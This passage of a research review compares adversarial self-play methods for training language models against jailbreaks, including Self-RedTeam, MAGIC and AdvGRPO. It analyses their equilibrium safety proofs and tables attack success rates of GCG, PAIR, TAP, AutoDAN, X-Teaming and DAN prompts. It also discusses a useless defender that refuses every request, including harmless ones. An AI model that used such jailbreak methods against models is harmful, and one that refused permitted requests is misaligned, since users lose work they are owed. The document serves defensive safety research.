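3. A defender who refuses everything gets at least 0 against any attacker. The equilibrium defender could gain by switching to this policy, which is a contradiction.

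The second step treats the answer to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the defender answers a prompt unsafely with probability s, and that its payoff is −1 for an unsafe answer and g for a safe one. Its expected payoff on that prompt is (1 − s)g − s. Equilibrium requires only that this is no lower than the equilibrium payoff. If the equilibrium payoff is 0, s can be as high as g/(1 + g), so with g = 1 the defender could answer unsafely half the time. This can happen only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because an unsafe answer to any other prompt would lower the defender's payoff and so would not be part of a best response.

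The theorem also allows a useless defender. If some harmful prompt has no better answer than a refusal, an attacker who always sends it and a defender who refuses everything are in equilibrium. Self-RedTeam discourages this by including harmless requests in training and penalising refusals of them. Liu and colleagues describe the added rules as constraints on each player's policies, and argue that the theorem still applies unchanged. But a constraint against refusing harmless requests excludes the defender that refuses everything, which the third step of the proof depends on. The proof can be repaired if some permitted defender refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one, but assuming this is close to assuming that the training problem is already solved.

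Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, train two separate models and use a stricter equilibrium, subgame perfection, which requires the defender to give a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback with a reward of at least 0, and define unsafe answers as those with a negative reward. Their theorem follows because a best response gives positive probability only to answers with the highest reward for that prompt. That reward is at least 0 because the fallback is available, so an unsafe answer has probability zero. This guarantee applies to each sampled answer, whereas Self-RedTeam's theorem, as Wen and colleagues point out, guarantees safety only in expectation.

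A defender that answers every prompt optimally is safe whoever writes the prompts, so the theorem describes the goal of training but doesn't show that training against one attacker achieves it. Testing can't confirm that a defender answers every prompt optimally either. If it safely answers 10,000 attacks drawn at random from some source, its failure rate on that source is probably below 0.03%, but it could still fail every time on another kind of prompt. In both theorems, "safe" means safe according to the reward model, which can misjudge answers.

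### What the trained defenders did against held-out attacks

By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender answered harmlessly nearly 100% of the time against its own attacker. Liu and colleagues then tested the trained models with X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation. X-Teaming succeeded on 88% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and on 80% after training. For the versions with three and 14 billion parameters, success fell from 88% to 62% and from 76% to 66%. The training game had only one turn, so the defender had not trained against attacks of this kind.

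Wen and colleagues tested both training methods on Qwen2.5-7B with attacks that neither method had used in training. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Held-out attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request left unchanged | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
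| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Training helped, and the three models rank in the same order in every row. Treated as a zero-sum game, the table has a saddle point at MAGIC against AutoDAN-Turbo, with a value of 45.3% safe answers. Leaving out AutoDAN-Turbo would have raised the value to 64.4%, overstating the guarantee by 19 points. Adding X-Teaming would lower the value below 45.3%. X-Teaming broke MAGIC on 85.4% of requests and the original model on 94.9%, although this score counts a request as broken if any of ten attempts succeeds. Per attempt, the success rates were 43.0% and 50.7%.

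The same defender looks much safer on fixed lists of prompts. On the adversarial part of WildGuardTest, MAGIC lowered attack success from 36.5% to 2.3%. Qwen3Guard judged this test and had also provided the training rewards, so part of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

It is less certain that the game itself made the models safer. Wen and colleagues trained one defender against a frozen attacker and another with no attacker. Adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded 12.7% of the time against each of these defenders, compared with 19.8% against the defender trained with the full method. The full method did better on harmless prompts written to look harmful. Its defender complied with 96.8% of them, compared with 91.6% for the defender trained against a frozen attacker and 49.6% for the one trained without an attacker. Training against an attacker that was also learning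 seems to have helped the defender learn when not to refuse.

Self-RedTeam reports a more favourable result for self-play. For the 14-billion-parameter model, attack success on WildJailbreak was 37.2% after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. Both versions received the same supplementary fine-tuning. On DAN, a public collection of jailbreak prompts from 2023, attack success was about the same, at 10.6% after self-play and 10.4% after training on fixed attacks. Self-play also led the attacker to use more varied tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

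Other groups have confirmed only part of Self-RedTeam's improvement. Three papers report the following attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Report | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% to 48.9% | 39.0% to 22.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% to 44.2% | 32.7% to 32.3% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% to 41.1% | 39.3% to 36.6% |

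The large gain on WildJailbreak appears in all three reports, but the gain on DAN almost disappears in the second and third. Different judges or different versions of the trained model could explain this. WildJailbreak is the easier test for Self-RedTeam, because the method trains on requests from another part of the same dataset. DAN is further from the training data, so results on it are better evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar attacks.

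Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method, AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker first and then updates the attacker and defender in turn. Training with a 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced attack success from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. They suggest that the attacker had settled on a narrow set of approaches and so prepared the defender poorly for others. A stronger attack search helped. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 31.7% with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21.2% with the 14-billion-parameter one, although the defender trained with the larger attacker also refused more harmless prompts.

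AdvGRPO's training rewards settled after about 500 steps, probably because this particular attacker had stopped finding new attacks rather than because training had reached an equilibrium. A list of prompts from 2023 still succeeded about a quarter of the time, and a best-responding attacker should do at least as well as that list.
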